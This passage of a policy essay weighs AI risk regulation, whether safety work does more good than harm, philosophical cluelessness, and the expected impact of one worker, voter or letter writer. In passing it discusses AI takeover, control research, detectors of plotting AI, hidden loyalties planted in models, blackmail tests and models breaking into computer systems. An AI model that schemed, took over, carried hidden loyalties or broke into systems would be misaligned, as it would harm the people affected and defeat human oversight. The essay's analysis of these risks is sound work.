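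On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but Bloomberg also reported him saying "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His tone changed a great deal in two months, while policy went from almost nothing to a set of promises.

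It is hard to say how much of this was due to public pressure. Most Americans were already uneasy about AI, so their unease alone can't explain a change within two weeks. Around the same time, companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, Coxon resigned, the heads of five developers called for a slowdown, and the election was weeks away. Any of these could have influenced the White House, and each made the others more newsworthy.

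The content of the measures is better evidence than their timing. A voluntary accord contains only what the companies signing it will accept, and the June order became weaker after the industry objected. I think that public alarm and the incidents behind it made the administration want to act, and that companies had a large say in what it did.

Trump's speech in Shenzhen also suggests that the electoral threat has limits. He rejected strong regulation even though his party had lost both houses of Congress 16 days earlier. He can't run for president again, so he has less to fear from voters than most politicians, including other Republicans. Some in the party did want to respond to the loss. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that the party had lost ground on AI safety and should write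 the accord into law before 2028.

### Laws without a limit

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that lawmakers have not addressed the danger. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. Neither limits how capable a model may be, how much computing power a company may use or how quickly it may improve its systems. A company that publishes a safety plan, follows it and reports its accidents could lawfully build a superintelligence in California. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law.

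Enforcement is weak too. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. At that rate, the largest fine for a violation of SB 53 equals about 16 minutes of its revenue, and bad publicity would probably cost the company more than the fine.

The European Union's AI Act is stronger. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks as well as describe them, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act does not limit how capable a model can be, and its power comes from control of the European market. The Commission therefore has little influence over recursive self-improvement at an American company, because the company could use a model for its own research without selling it.

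So the sceptic's factual claim is correct, but the laws aren't useless, because disclosure starts to build the records that a cap on research computing or a waiting period would need. The laws may also strengthen the weakest step in Wiblin's account. He expects future incidents to make people care much more about AI, and companies in California now have to report serious incidents they might otherwise have kept secret.

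The stronger objection is that legislation is slow. The RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect in January 2027, nearly two years later and without its toughest clause. A federal bill introduced in the new Congress and moving at the same speed would take effect around the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Legislatures can act much faster after a shock. In 2008, Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue within three weeks of the collapse of Lehman Brothers, partly because the Treasury already had a proposal ready.

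## Whether helpful actions can be told from harmful ones

A law that Congress passes within three weeks of a shock can still make things worse, and so can safety research. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's total effect is good or bad, which is a worse problem than not knowing how large the effect is. A donor who can't tell whether a charity will save ten lives or a thousand still has a reason to give, but may have none if the charity might cause more deaths than it prevents.

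### How good work could do harm

Work meant to make AI safer can also do harm. Suppose researchers invent a way to detect an AI that is plotting against its users. A company might adopt the detector in place of a better method. The detector might work well enough on today's models to convince executives that they have solved the problem. Or it might work perfectly, and a small group planning to seize power could then rely on its AI systems to obey. Karnofsky gave versions of these cases in the July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, and added that a person can do great safety work and still do harm overall by annoying the wrong person.

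False confidence is a realistic worry. Anyone who looked only at Claude Sonnet 4.5's nearly perfect results on Anthropic's blackmail tests would have trusted the model too much.

Safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made later language models more obedient and less offensive. It also helped turn them into ChatGPT, whose success drew a lot of money into the industry. People in the field still disagree about whether the method has done more good than harm.

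Regulating AI often involves a trade-off between preventing accidents and preventing concentration of power. If a government licenses only two or three companies to train the most capable models, inspectors have fewer places to watch and fewer developers can make a fatal mistake. But whoever controls those companies becomes more powerful. Spreading the technology widely has the opposite effects. Karnofsky thinks nearly every AI policy favours one of these goals over the other, so its chance of doing harm approaches 50%. He thinks even alignment research affects this balance, because lawmakers respond to how solvable alignment looks.

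Even protecting AI models from sabotage, which seems harmless by comparison, might make a race between the US and China more likely. In the same interview, Wiblin described a hope, set out in a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that fear of sabotage would discourage the two countries from racing. A government has a reason to hesitate if it suspects a rival of hiding instructions in the government's own military AI, and a reliable defence would remove that reason. Karnofsky replied that frightened governments might race anyway, each expecting the other to take the risk.

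### What a 60% chance of doing good is worth

Suppose an action will do either an amount of good *X* or an equal amount of harm, and the chance of good is *p*. Its expected value is

*pX* − (1 − *p*)*X* = (2*p* − 1)*X*

Suppose a policy will either save 1,000 lives or cause 1,000 deaths, and *p* is the probability that it saves them. If *p* is 0.6, the policy saves 200 lives in expectation. At 0.51 it saves 20, and at 0.5 it saves none. Lowering *p* by nine percentage points, from 0.6 to 0.51, therefore removes 90% of the expected benefit.

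The formula also shows why investigating before acting can be worthwhile. If a study could reveal in advance whether the policy would help, the government would adopt it only in the good case. With *p* at 0.51, that would save 510 lives in expectation instead of 20. Real studies give less certain answers, and they take time that a government may not have.

The possible good from an action, *G*, may differ in size from the possible harm, *H*. The action is worth taking only when *p*, the chance that it helps, is greater than *H*/(*G* + *H*). If the harm would be twice as large as the good, *p* has to exceed two-thirds, so a 60% chance of helping is not enough.

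Many actions have no effect, good or bad. Wiblin thinks this is by far the most likely outcome of most work on AI. The chance of having no effect brings an action's expected value closer to zero but doesn't change whether it is positive or negative.

### Wiblin's 60% and Karnofsky's 50%

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone working on a well-defined AI safety project could be about 60% confident of doing good, or only 51%. Wiblin defended the higher figure for effects over the next 20 to 50 years, citing work on alignment, security and interpretability. He thought 51% sounded more realistic for effects over a billion years.

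Karnofsky put it lower still, at "50+ε%", where ε stands for a tiny positive number. He worries about AI systems taking over and about the wrong people taking over, and reducing one danger often increases the other. Each time he returns to a proposal, he thinks of new ways it could help or harm. He mostly agreed with Wiblin about projects with modest aims, but said people usually go into AI because they hope to affect the whole future.

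Luke Muehlhauser, who has led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, has similarly said that almost all the policy interventions he looked into seemed as likely to do harm as good. If that is right, a person who picks one at random should expect to achieve nothing on balance. But "almost all" leaves exceptions, and finding them is a large part of a grantmaker's job.

All these figures are personal judgements. Nobody has gone through a large sample of past AI safety projects and counted how many helped. This would be hard to do, because people still disagree about cases as old as the 2017 training method.

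Karnofsky thinks uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms also arises outside AI. Someone who hands out bed nets against malaria can be confident of protecting children this year, but has almost no idea how the nets will affect all future generations. AI has the added difficulty that people who care about it want opposite things. Nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but almost any proposal about AI has a coalition working against it.

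Wiblin objected that 51% seemed too gloomy for the field as a whole. He suggested that doubling the number of people working on every kind of AI safety would very probably improve the result. Karnofsky agreed, because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose each person's work has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, independently of everyone else. The combined work of 600 people, Stephen McAleese's estimate of the size of the technical field in 2025, would then have about a 69% chance of doing more good than harm. For 10,000 people, the chance would be about 98%.

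Independence is a strong assumption because AI safety researchers read the same papers, work for the same few companies and share many of the same beliefs. If one of those beliefs is wrong and makes their work harmful, adding more people who hold it increases the harm.

### Where the estimate disappears

An estimate that an action has just over a 50% chance of doing good still favours acting when the possible good and harm are equal. Some philosophers argue that people aren't justified in making even that estimate.

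In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. The bandit could not have known that she was a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, and Lenman thinks everyone is in a similar position. Small actions change when people meet and conceive children, and so change who exists. Those people's actions then have further effects of their own, so anyone can foresee only a tiny part of what their actions will cause. Lenman meant this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the problem is just as serious for other plausible moral theories, since they also give consequences some weight.

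The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects can be treated as cancelling out. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can give an independent defence of this principle, but argues that practical reasoning would collapse without it. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves accepts the reply for what she calls simple cases. For example, driving to a meeting about AI policy might delay a stranger's car and so lead to the conception of a future tyrant, but so might staying at home. The driver has no reason to think a tyrant more likely in one case than in the other, and so can ignore the possibility.

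In a complex case, by contrast, there are real reasons to think an action will make the distant future better and real reasons to think it will make it worse, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Much AI safety work fits this description. Alignment research may prevent a takeover, and it may also make AI more profitable and speed up the race. Those reasons don't cancel just because nobody knows which is stronger. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited (2019)* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would leave people clueless more often than Greaves thinks.)

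DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, goes further. Anthony DiGiovanni's main concern is what he calls unawareness. People picture many possible futures only vaguely, such as one in which "humans stay in control", and they haven't thought of other futures at all. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Someone who prefers one action to another for the sake of everybody, everywhere and always, needs grounds for expecting its total consequences to be better.
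2. If that person's picture of the consequences is vague enough, there are no such grounds.
3. Everybody's picture of the total consequences is that vague.

It follows that, on these impartial grounds, nobody has a reason to prefer any action to any other.

The second step leaves no single estimate. Suppose a researcher puts the chance that an alignment project does good at 52%, but no evidence favors that figure over 48%. DiGiovanni thinks that choosing either one is arbitrary, and that an honest researcher would keep the whole range of defensible figures, perhaps from 45% to 60%. By the formula above, the expected value then lies anywhere between −0.1*X* and +0.2*X*, so it can't be called positive, negative or zero.

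This differs in practice from a tie. If the project had exactly a 50% chance of doing good, any small extra benefit, say 0.01*X*, would be enough to justify it. With the range, the same benefit only moves the limits to −0.09*X* and +0.21*X*, so the researcher still can't tell whether the project is justified.

A range of defensible figures can still support a verdict. If the range ran from 51% to 70%, the project would be worthwhile at every figure in it. The argument therefore depends heavily on its third step, the claim that people know so little that the range includes figures both above and below 50%.

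DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on AI control, which is meant to stop possibly misaligned AI systems from doing damage. In one version of the example, the research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that rogue AI systems permanently control the future and 1 point more likely that benevolent people do. The remaining point goes to other outcomes, which are worth almost nothing. If a future under benevolent people is worth 2 units and one under rogue AI is worth 0.7, the research raises expected value by about 0.006 units. If the first is worth only 0.2 units, the research lowers it by about 0.012.

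In this version, half of the probability that the research takes from rogue AI goes to nearly worthless outcomes, so the research does harm whenever a future under benevolent people is worth less than about 1.4 units, twice the value of a future under rogue AI. If a future under rogue AI were worthless too, the research would help on either figure. DiGiovanni thinks such a future might be fairly good, because AI systems might be less stubborn than people about moral questions. Many readers will rule that out, but they would still have to consider another of his versions, in which control research makes a takeover more likely by making companies complacent.

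In August 2026, the EA Forum invited criticism of this reasoning during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week*. A related competition drew 76 essays. The judges, who included DiGiovanni, awarded prizes but said the winning essays hadn't significantly changed their minds.

One winner, Magnus Vinding, objected that the verdict disappears too abruptly. If an action helps on 99 defensible estimates and harms on one, DiGiovanni's rule treats the case like an even split. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One way to measure them is to divide the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A project with a range from −0.1*X* to +0.2*X*, compared with doing nothing (counted as zero), scores 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or one-third, which is a weak preference for acting. One judge replied that the limits of such ranges are so vague that the score would be as arbitrary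 as the single figure it replaced.

Another objection is that people make sensible decisions in everyday life despite being unaware of many things. DiGiovanni answers that in familiar situations people understand how things work or have a record of success. He thinks they have neither when they aim to improve the whole future, and that altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse their conclusions. This seems a good reason to distrust confident claims about the next billion years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that blocking an AI system from explaining how to make a pathogen will lower the risk of an attack next year.

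DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters. People can still be guided by honesty, compassion and loyalty to those they love, even if they can't compare the total consequences of their actions.

### Cowen's agnosticism

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks radical uncertainty is a reason to go ahead with AI. In his 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he points out that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had much idea of what they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the one where everybody dies. He thinks people argue themselves into pessimism because they can easily describe destruction but struggle to imagine how a transformed society would hold together.

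Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He objects mainly to slowing AI down. Two months later, in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that people who worry about AI are too ready to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from having no idea what will happen to expecting that it will be fine. If astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, and nobody would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred possibilities, such as that the aliens are scientists, missionaries or long dead, doesn't make an attack only 1% likely, because they aren't equally probable.

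Alexander also considers whether history supports a low starting estimate of the risk from AI. No major invention since farming has killed everybody, which suggests a risk near zero. But he says that each more intelligent species of human ancestor wiped out the one before it, which suggests a risk near 100%. Choosing between these comparisons requires arguing about AI itself, which Cowen declined to do.

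Alexander is right that uncertainty doesn't make an outcome safe. He is less convincing when he says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance. "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" would then each get 50%, though at most one of them can be true. The answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, which is the same problem he found in the list of aliens' motives. DiGiovanni would say that complete ignorance doesn't support any number. Alexander doesn't claim to be ignorant himself, and gave a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction.

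Cowen's better argument is that nobody can choose to keep things as they are. He thinks America's long period of safety and slow technological change is ending whatever happens to AI. Refusing to board a plane that might crash makes sense only if the passengers can stay safely on the ground. This supports a common reply to sign uncertainty, that doing nothing is as uncertain as doing something. A person who stays out of AI policy because getting involved might backfire is also taking a risk.

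But the same reasoning applies to going ahead at full speed, which Marginal Revolution's essay recommends. Cowen justifies this by predicting immense benefits and longer American dominance, and by assuming that countries won't cooperate. These are also forecasts about a radically new technology, so if he is agnostic about the dangers, he should be agnostic about these forecasts too. The reply about inaction doesn't restore a reason to act either, because if nobody can compare an action with doing nothing, the uncertainty supports neither.

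### Too early and too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, a city could have planned around trams at little cost, but few people foresaw the suburbs, motorways and smog that cars would bring. Fifty years later everyone could see these effects, but millions of people lived where they couldn't manage without a car.

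AI was still in its early stage in 2023, and Amodei says models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception. Today's models have broken into real computer systems, so the evidence is much better. But more than a billion people use AI, and companies have built their finances around its growth. If a misaligned superintelligence takes over, correction at the late stage will be impossible rather than just slow and expensive.

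The dilemma is less absolute than it sounds, because people can learn more about AI before they lose control of it. As of 2026, people have learned a good deal about how AI systems fail, and still only a few companies build the most capable ones. A period like this may be the best time to act, although nobody can be sure of recognising it while it lasts.

Collingridge thought that people who have to decide in ignorance should prefer choices that reveal mistakes quickly, do little harm when wrong and are easy to reverse. By that standard, a 14-day waiting period is a good early step, because a company can measure what it costs and then lengthen or abandon it. Destroying data centres, which Plan A reserves for use if the deal collapses, is very hard to reverse.

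### Keeping options open

Collingridge's advice relies on option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. Wiblin applied this idea to the conflict between concentrating AI and spreading it. If nobody knows whether misalignment or a human power grab is the greater danger, people could prepare policies against both and choose between them when that becomes clearer.

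Karnofsky called keeping options open "kind of a bad concept" where governments are concerned. A company or charity that keeps its options open can usually expect to make the later choice itself, with roughly the same aims. When campaigners help a government gain a new power, somebody else will decide how to use it, and the campaigners don't know who will be in office. The records of computing power that Lifland wants companies to publish could help one administration enforce a waiting period, but they could also help another decide which data centres to seize.

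The objection is strong, but it applies to some powers more than others. A law that expires after two years unless Congress renews it gives a future president less to misuse than a permanent licensing agency does. Public information is also less dangerous than information that only the security services hold. Leaving a government without powers carries risk too, because officials in an emergency may improvise broader ones.

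People can also keep their options open by saving money, learning about AI or building skills. DiGiovanni mentions that saving resources might survive his argument, although he has doubts. The savings may come too late, and a person who waits may miss a good, short-lived opportunity. This is a serious drawback if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's median date.

### Actions that hold up

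Some people hope to avoid uncertainty about whether their actions help or harm by choosing robustly good ones, which help on several different views of where the danger lies. Karnofsky thought in 2021 that a few such actions existed. In 2025 he said he would probably argue with almost anyone who felt certain their work was beneficial. But an action can be robust without being certain to help, because it only has to look good to people who disagree about most other things.

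Karnofsky's comparison of two kinds of computer security shows that actions can differ in how much they help when only some companies take them. One kind stops outsiders from stealing a model. If ten companies have equally good models and three of them make theirs impossible to steal, a thief can steal from one of the other seven, so the protection does little good until all ten have it. The other kind stops anyone from planting hidden loyalties in a model. If attackers have corrupted seven companies' models, the three uncorrupted models are still extremely useful, and each additional company that protects itself helps.

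Preventing hidden loyalties also makes it harder both for an executive to build an AI that secretly serves them and for a misaligned AI to pass its aims on to its successors. Other measures that reduce one of these dangers usually increase the other. Wiblin's point about deterrence still counts against this work, since secure governments may race with less fear. But that harm depends on how governments react, whereas testers can check whether the defence works, which mostly determines the benefit.

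The rival plans for AI mostly agree on early steps such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. These steps are robust in a similar way, but they could also backfire. An incident report might teach a criminal how an attack worked, or alarm one government into racing against another. Campaigners can reduce some of these risks through the details of what they propose, for example by asking for publication to be delayed until companies have repaired the fault.

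None of this would satisfy DiGiovanni, who thinks even the most careful action has effects nobody has imagined. But people with less demanding standards can use it to rank their choices, since some proposals could backfire in obvious ways and others would backfire only through an unlikely chain of events.

### Fifty years instead of a billion

Shortening the time horizon changes these estimates most. Wiblin's 60% and Karnofsky's 50+ε% mostly answer different questions, and a person who cares about the next fifty years can use Wiblin's figure without settling whether humans or AI systems would make better use of distant galaxies. A shorter horizon usually means much lower stakes in other fields, but the feared AI catastrophe could come within a decade and kill eight billion people who are already alive.

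Some philosophers defend a related idea called bracketing, in which people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. DiGiovanni has some sympathy with it but worries that people can group the effects in different ways and get different answers. Someone who sets aside everything after 2076 still cares about what happens then, and needs a reason other than convenience for leaving it out.

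People who care mainly about those now living, or who think they owe them more than they owe future generations, don't need such a defence of the shorter horizon. Even over that horizon, they can't be sure whether some actions will help or harm. A detector that makes executives overconfident, or a licence that gives one company too much power, could do its harm within five years. But harm that arrives so soon also leaves evidence, so regulators can check whether companies ran greater risks after adopting the detector and whether the licensed company abused its position, and change the rules while there is still time.

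## How much one person can expect to change

An action that clearly does more good than harm may still do too little to be worth one person's time. Whether AI ends in catastrophe depends on governments, companies and millions of voters, and the outcome will almost certainly be the same whatever one ordinary person does. That person would give up evenings, money or a career and probably change nothing. This argument still applies if a good plan exists and politicians respond to pressure, because other people can supply the pressure.

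The usual reply is to multiply one person's chance of changing the outcome by the value of the change. Researchers have worked this out most carefully for elections, where the rules define exactly how many votes it takes to win.

### What a vote is worth

Pivotal probability is the chance that one person's contribution decides a collective outcome. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference*, estimated it for the 2008 US presidential election from forecasts made a week before. One vote decides the presidency only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state, so they multiplied the probabilities of those two events. The average voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

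Voting makes little sense for someone who cares only about themselves, because one vote is so unlikely to decide an election. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) gives the example of an election with a million voters in which each candidate is expected to get between 47% and 53% of the vote. The result could be anything from a 60,000-vote loss to a 60,000-vote win, so one vote has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of deciding it. A voter who would personally gain $10,000 if their candidate won can expect to gain about eight cents by voting.

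The result is very different for a voter who cares about other people. Suppose the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, and a third of citizens vote. The benefit to all three million citizens is $30 million, and a 1 in 120,000 chance of providing it is worth $250. The size of the country makes no difference, because with ten times as many voters, each vote would be a tenth as likely to decide the election, but ten times as many people would benefit. If the better candidate in 2008 was worth $10 to each of 300 million Americans, an average vote was worth $50, and a vote in the four closest states was worth $300.

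The philosopher Jason Brennan disagrees. In an example quoted in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett 2020), a candidate is worth $33 billion to the country, and each of 122 million voters has a 50.5% chance of supporting that candidate. A vote is then worth less than 10⁻²⁶⁴⁹ dollars. The value is this small because the example treats voters as independent coin tosses with a known bias. Luck would almost never move the result by more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the candidate is virtually certain to win by about one point. Real forecasters don't know the average voter's chance of supporting a candidate to within half a percentage point.

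Barnett gives two conditions that together make voting worthwhile for somebody who wants to benefit the public. Let *N* be the number of citizens, *b* the average benefit to each if the better candidate wins, *c* the cost of voting and *d* the chance that one vote makes or breaks a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, a vote is worth

½ × *b* × *N* × *d*

This is greater than *c* whenever *d* is at least 1/*N* and *b* is more than twice *c*. Barnett argues that *d* is usually that high if both candidates have at least a 10% chance of winning.

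The philosopher Toby Ord has a similar proof, which Andrew Gelman discusses in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). It works for elections that aren't foregone conclusions. Gelman notes that in a presidential election in California, the chance of a tie is far less than one divided by the number of voters, because everybody knows which party will win the state.

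### When the system absorbs the contribution

Other collective efforts can resemble the California case. Peter Singer and other philosophers have argued that one person's average effect should equal the group's effect divided by the number of people in it. If farmers raise 250,000 fewer chickens each time another 10,000 people stop eating them, each of those people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds. That averages out to 25 birds, about what one person eats in a year.

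In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that this argument fails when people know they are far from a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, leaving a buffer of unsold shirts. Richard would print 25,000 next month only if sales passed 18,000. Customers who know these figures can tell they have almost no chance of being buyer number 18,001, so buying a shirt has almost no effect on how many Richard prints.

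A letter to a politician could also have no effect. If a senator's office gets 50 letters a month about AI and would react only to 5,000, one more is practically useless. But a letter writer rarely knows either number. If the office might react at any total up to 10,000 and the writer has no idea how many letters others will send, the chance of sending the one that triggers a reaction is small but not negligible.

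In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), Richard Chappell points out that a buffer large enough to make one person's act futile may do the same to a whole group's. If 500 letters would achieve nothing, a group of 500 has no more reason to write than one person does. A person is more likely to make a difference by joining a campaign large enough to pass the threshold, or by writing to somebody who gets less mail.

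Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks an act can help even when it makes no difference. Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, observes that people often vote to make some progress towards a candidate's victory, without imagining that their vote will decide the result. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, explains that on Nefsky's view an act can help if the outcome might not happen partly because too few people act that way, and might also happen partly because enough do.

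On Nefsky's account, passengers who bail out a sinking ship with buckets can help, unless infallible pumps would have started in time anyway. Nefsky adds that the resulting duty is to contribute often enough over time, so a person may skip some occasions. By the same reasoning, writing to a politician about an AI bill can help as long as nobody can be sure it will pass or fail regardless.

Asker argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards, one of which is that the reason to act must be strong enough to outweigh a minor inconvenience. The account also gives no way to measure how much an act helps, which is a problem for someone choosing between causes. Two acts can both help even if one does a thousand times more good, so people still need to estimate how much each achieves.

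### One more worker among 10,000

Here is such an estimate for AI, with numbers chosen purely for illustration. Suppose 10,000 people work on reducing the risk, doubling their number would solve 10% of the problem, and there is a 10% chance that AI kills all eight billion people. With logarithmic returns, where every doubling solves the same share, one more worker lowers the risk by

0.10 × 0.10 × log₂(10,001 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 0.0000014

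or 1.4 in a million. Multiplied by eight billion, that is about 11,500 lives in expectation.

The next table shows the results if a doubling solves only 1% of the problem, or if the work might do as much harm as good. As before, a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of harming leaves a fifth of the benefit, and odds of 51 to 49 leave a fiftieth.

| Share of the problem that a doubling solves | Certain to help | 60/40 | 51/49 |
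|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11,500 lives | 2,300 | 230 |
| 1% | 1,150 lives | 230 | 23 |

Even 23 lives is a lot for one career, but the worker could also save lives by donating. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, saving 23 people would cost $115,000, which many professionals could give over a working life. Saving 11,500 would cost $57.5 million. So some people would have a reason to keep their jobs and donate to a malaria charity if the most pessimistic figure in the table is right, while AI work would be a far better choice for nearly everyone if the most optimistic one is.

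Only the number of people alive is well established. The 10,000 workers are meant to include researchers, policy staff and campaigners, and nobody has counted them. Kwa chose 10% per doubling as the baseline for a typical hard problem. The 10% risk is an opinion that some experts share. Lohn (2026) notes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts often give their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI. The odds of helping are also a guess.

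The odds may also count some of the harm twice. If "a doubling solves 10%" describes the net effect of good and bad work, the 10% already includes the damage, and only the first column applies to an average worker. The other columns apply to somebody who thinks a doubling would solve 10% if all the work helped.

Another possible error is to count every new employee as a whole extra worker. If an organisation has one vacancy and would otherwise have hired someone 90% as good, taking the job adds only a tenth of a worker, which would save 1,150 lives in the most favourable case. Creating a new post or doing work nobody else would have done avoids this reduction. Volunteers rarely displace anybody, but they have less time. An hour a week is a fortieth of a full-time job, so it would save about 290 lives in the same favourable case if the volunteer achieved as much per hour as a professional,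 which is unlikely without training.

### Whether the chance is too small to count

Some people distrust any decision that rests on a chance of 1.4 in a million because it reminds them of "Pascal's mugging". In this story, a stranger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an astronomically large reward in exchange for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe the stranger, but he can't completely rule the promise out, and the reward is large enough to outweigh any doubt, so he hands over the wallet. A method of deciding that leads to this result seems flawed.

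In *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, Lewis (2023) replies that people act on one-in-a-million risks all the time. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and the chance that a failure causes a fatal crash on any given flight is below one in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure and plan for it before every take-off, and passengers don't see this as a case of Pascal's mugging.

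One worker's 1.4 in a million is only just above the level that Lewis defends, and most of the figures in the table correspond to smaller chances. But Lewis points out that any risk looks negligible if you divide it finely enough. He estimates that crossing one road without looking carries about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this thousands of times over a lifetime would run a considerable risk. The small effects of individual AI safety workers add up in the same way, and in the example 10,000 more workers would together lower the risk by one percentage point.

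Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* raises a subtler objection. Evidence is often too coarse to distinguish a very small probability from zero, so people sometimes have good reason to round down. Nobody has evidence precise enough to detect a single worker's effect on the risk from AI. But the 1.4 in a million, like the figure for voting, comes from dividing up a much larger estimate, in this case about the whole field. Someone who thinks that 10,000 more workers would help can't also round each one's effect down to zero. The objection is stronger against the larger estimate, because someone who can't tell from the evidence whether the field solves 1% of the problem per doubling or none of it has no total to divide.

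Thorstad criticizes the other half of the calculation, the size of the benefit. He thinks people who want to protect the distant future exaggerate its value, partly because they forget that humanity has to survive other dangers too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. On that assumption, one worker's 1.4 in a million is worth 14 billion lives. But if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect only about four more centuries after surviving this danger. At Bostrom's population, that is four billion future lives, and the worker's contribution falls to about 5,800 lives.

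Surviving for Bostrom's billion years is far harder than his calculation suggests. Thorstad calculates that even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long requires an extinction risk below about 1.6 in a million per century. Bostrom's large numbers therefore depend on the risk soon falling to a very low level and staying there, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. He also criticises calculations that assume the population will stay large.

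These corrections hardly affect the figure of 11,500, which counts only people alive today. If other disasters had a 10% chance of killing everyone in the same period, it would fall to about 10,400. A person can therefore accept all of Thorstad's criticisms and still think that work on AI is worthwhile, provided the danger is near and the guesses about tractability are roughly right.

### Help from people who keep their jobs

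Most people can't move into AI safety full time. Wiblin suggests seven projects for them, including telling friends, family and colleagues about their concerns, speaking up on social media, and contacting their elected representatives. He advises picking one and starting this week.

Wiblin thinks people decide which views are sensible partly by listening to people they trust. He suggests that people send good material to acquaintances who are starting to worry, or explain their own views in group chats where others find them credible. The largest effect may come from one of those acquaintances or chat members going on to work on AI full time. He adds that people outside the US and China might persuade their own government to treat recursive self-improvement as a national emergency, and other governments might then do the same.

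How far a conversation spreads depends on how many others each persuaded person goes on to persuade. If that number, *m*, averages less than one, the chain eventually reaches an average of 1/(1 − *m*) people, counting the first. That is two people when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Estimates of the value of talking to people therefore depend heavily on *m*, which nobody has measured for AI.

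Field experiments on other subjects give mixed evidence. In an experiment David Nickerson published in 2008, canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and urged whoever answered the door to vote. Turnout among the other voters in those homes rose about 60% as much as it did among the people who answered. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that contact from campaigns has almost no effect on which candidate Americans choose in general elections. Getting people to act on a view they already hold seems easier than changing a choice they make out of party loyalty. This is somewhat encouraging for Wiblin's approach, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast but few of them base their vote on it.

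Wiblin asks ordinary people to keep posting their real opinions about AI on social media. He says he sees bot accounts every day pushing the idea that most people want to speed up the AI race and oppose regulation. He doesn't know who pays for them, but thinks they probably mislead the journalists and officials who spend a lot of time on X. There are too few AI professionals to correct that impression without help from the public. Officials might not notice the public's posts, though, since a flood of posts from real people can look much like a flood from bots.

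The evidence for contacting politicians is stronger. In a study published in 2015, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would get phone calls from constituents supporting an anti-bullying bill. The calls raised the chance that a legislator supported the bill by about 12 percentage points. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico about a spending proposal and sent the results to randomly chosen legislators. Those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted, which suggests that politicians sometimes vote against public opinion because they don't know what it is.

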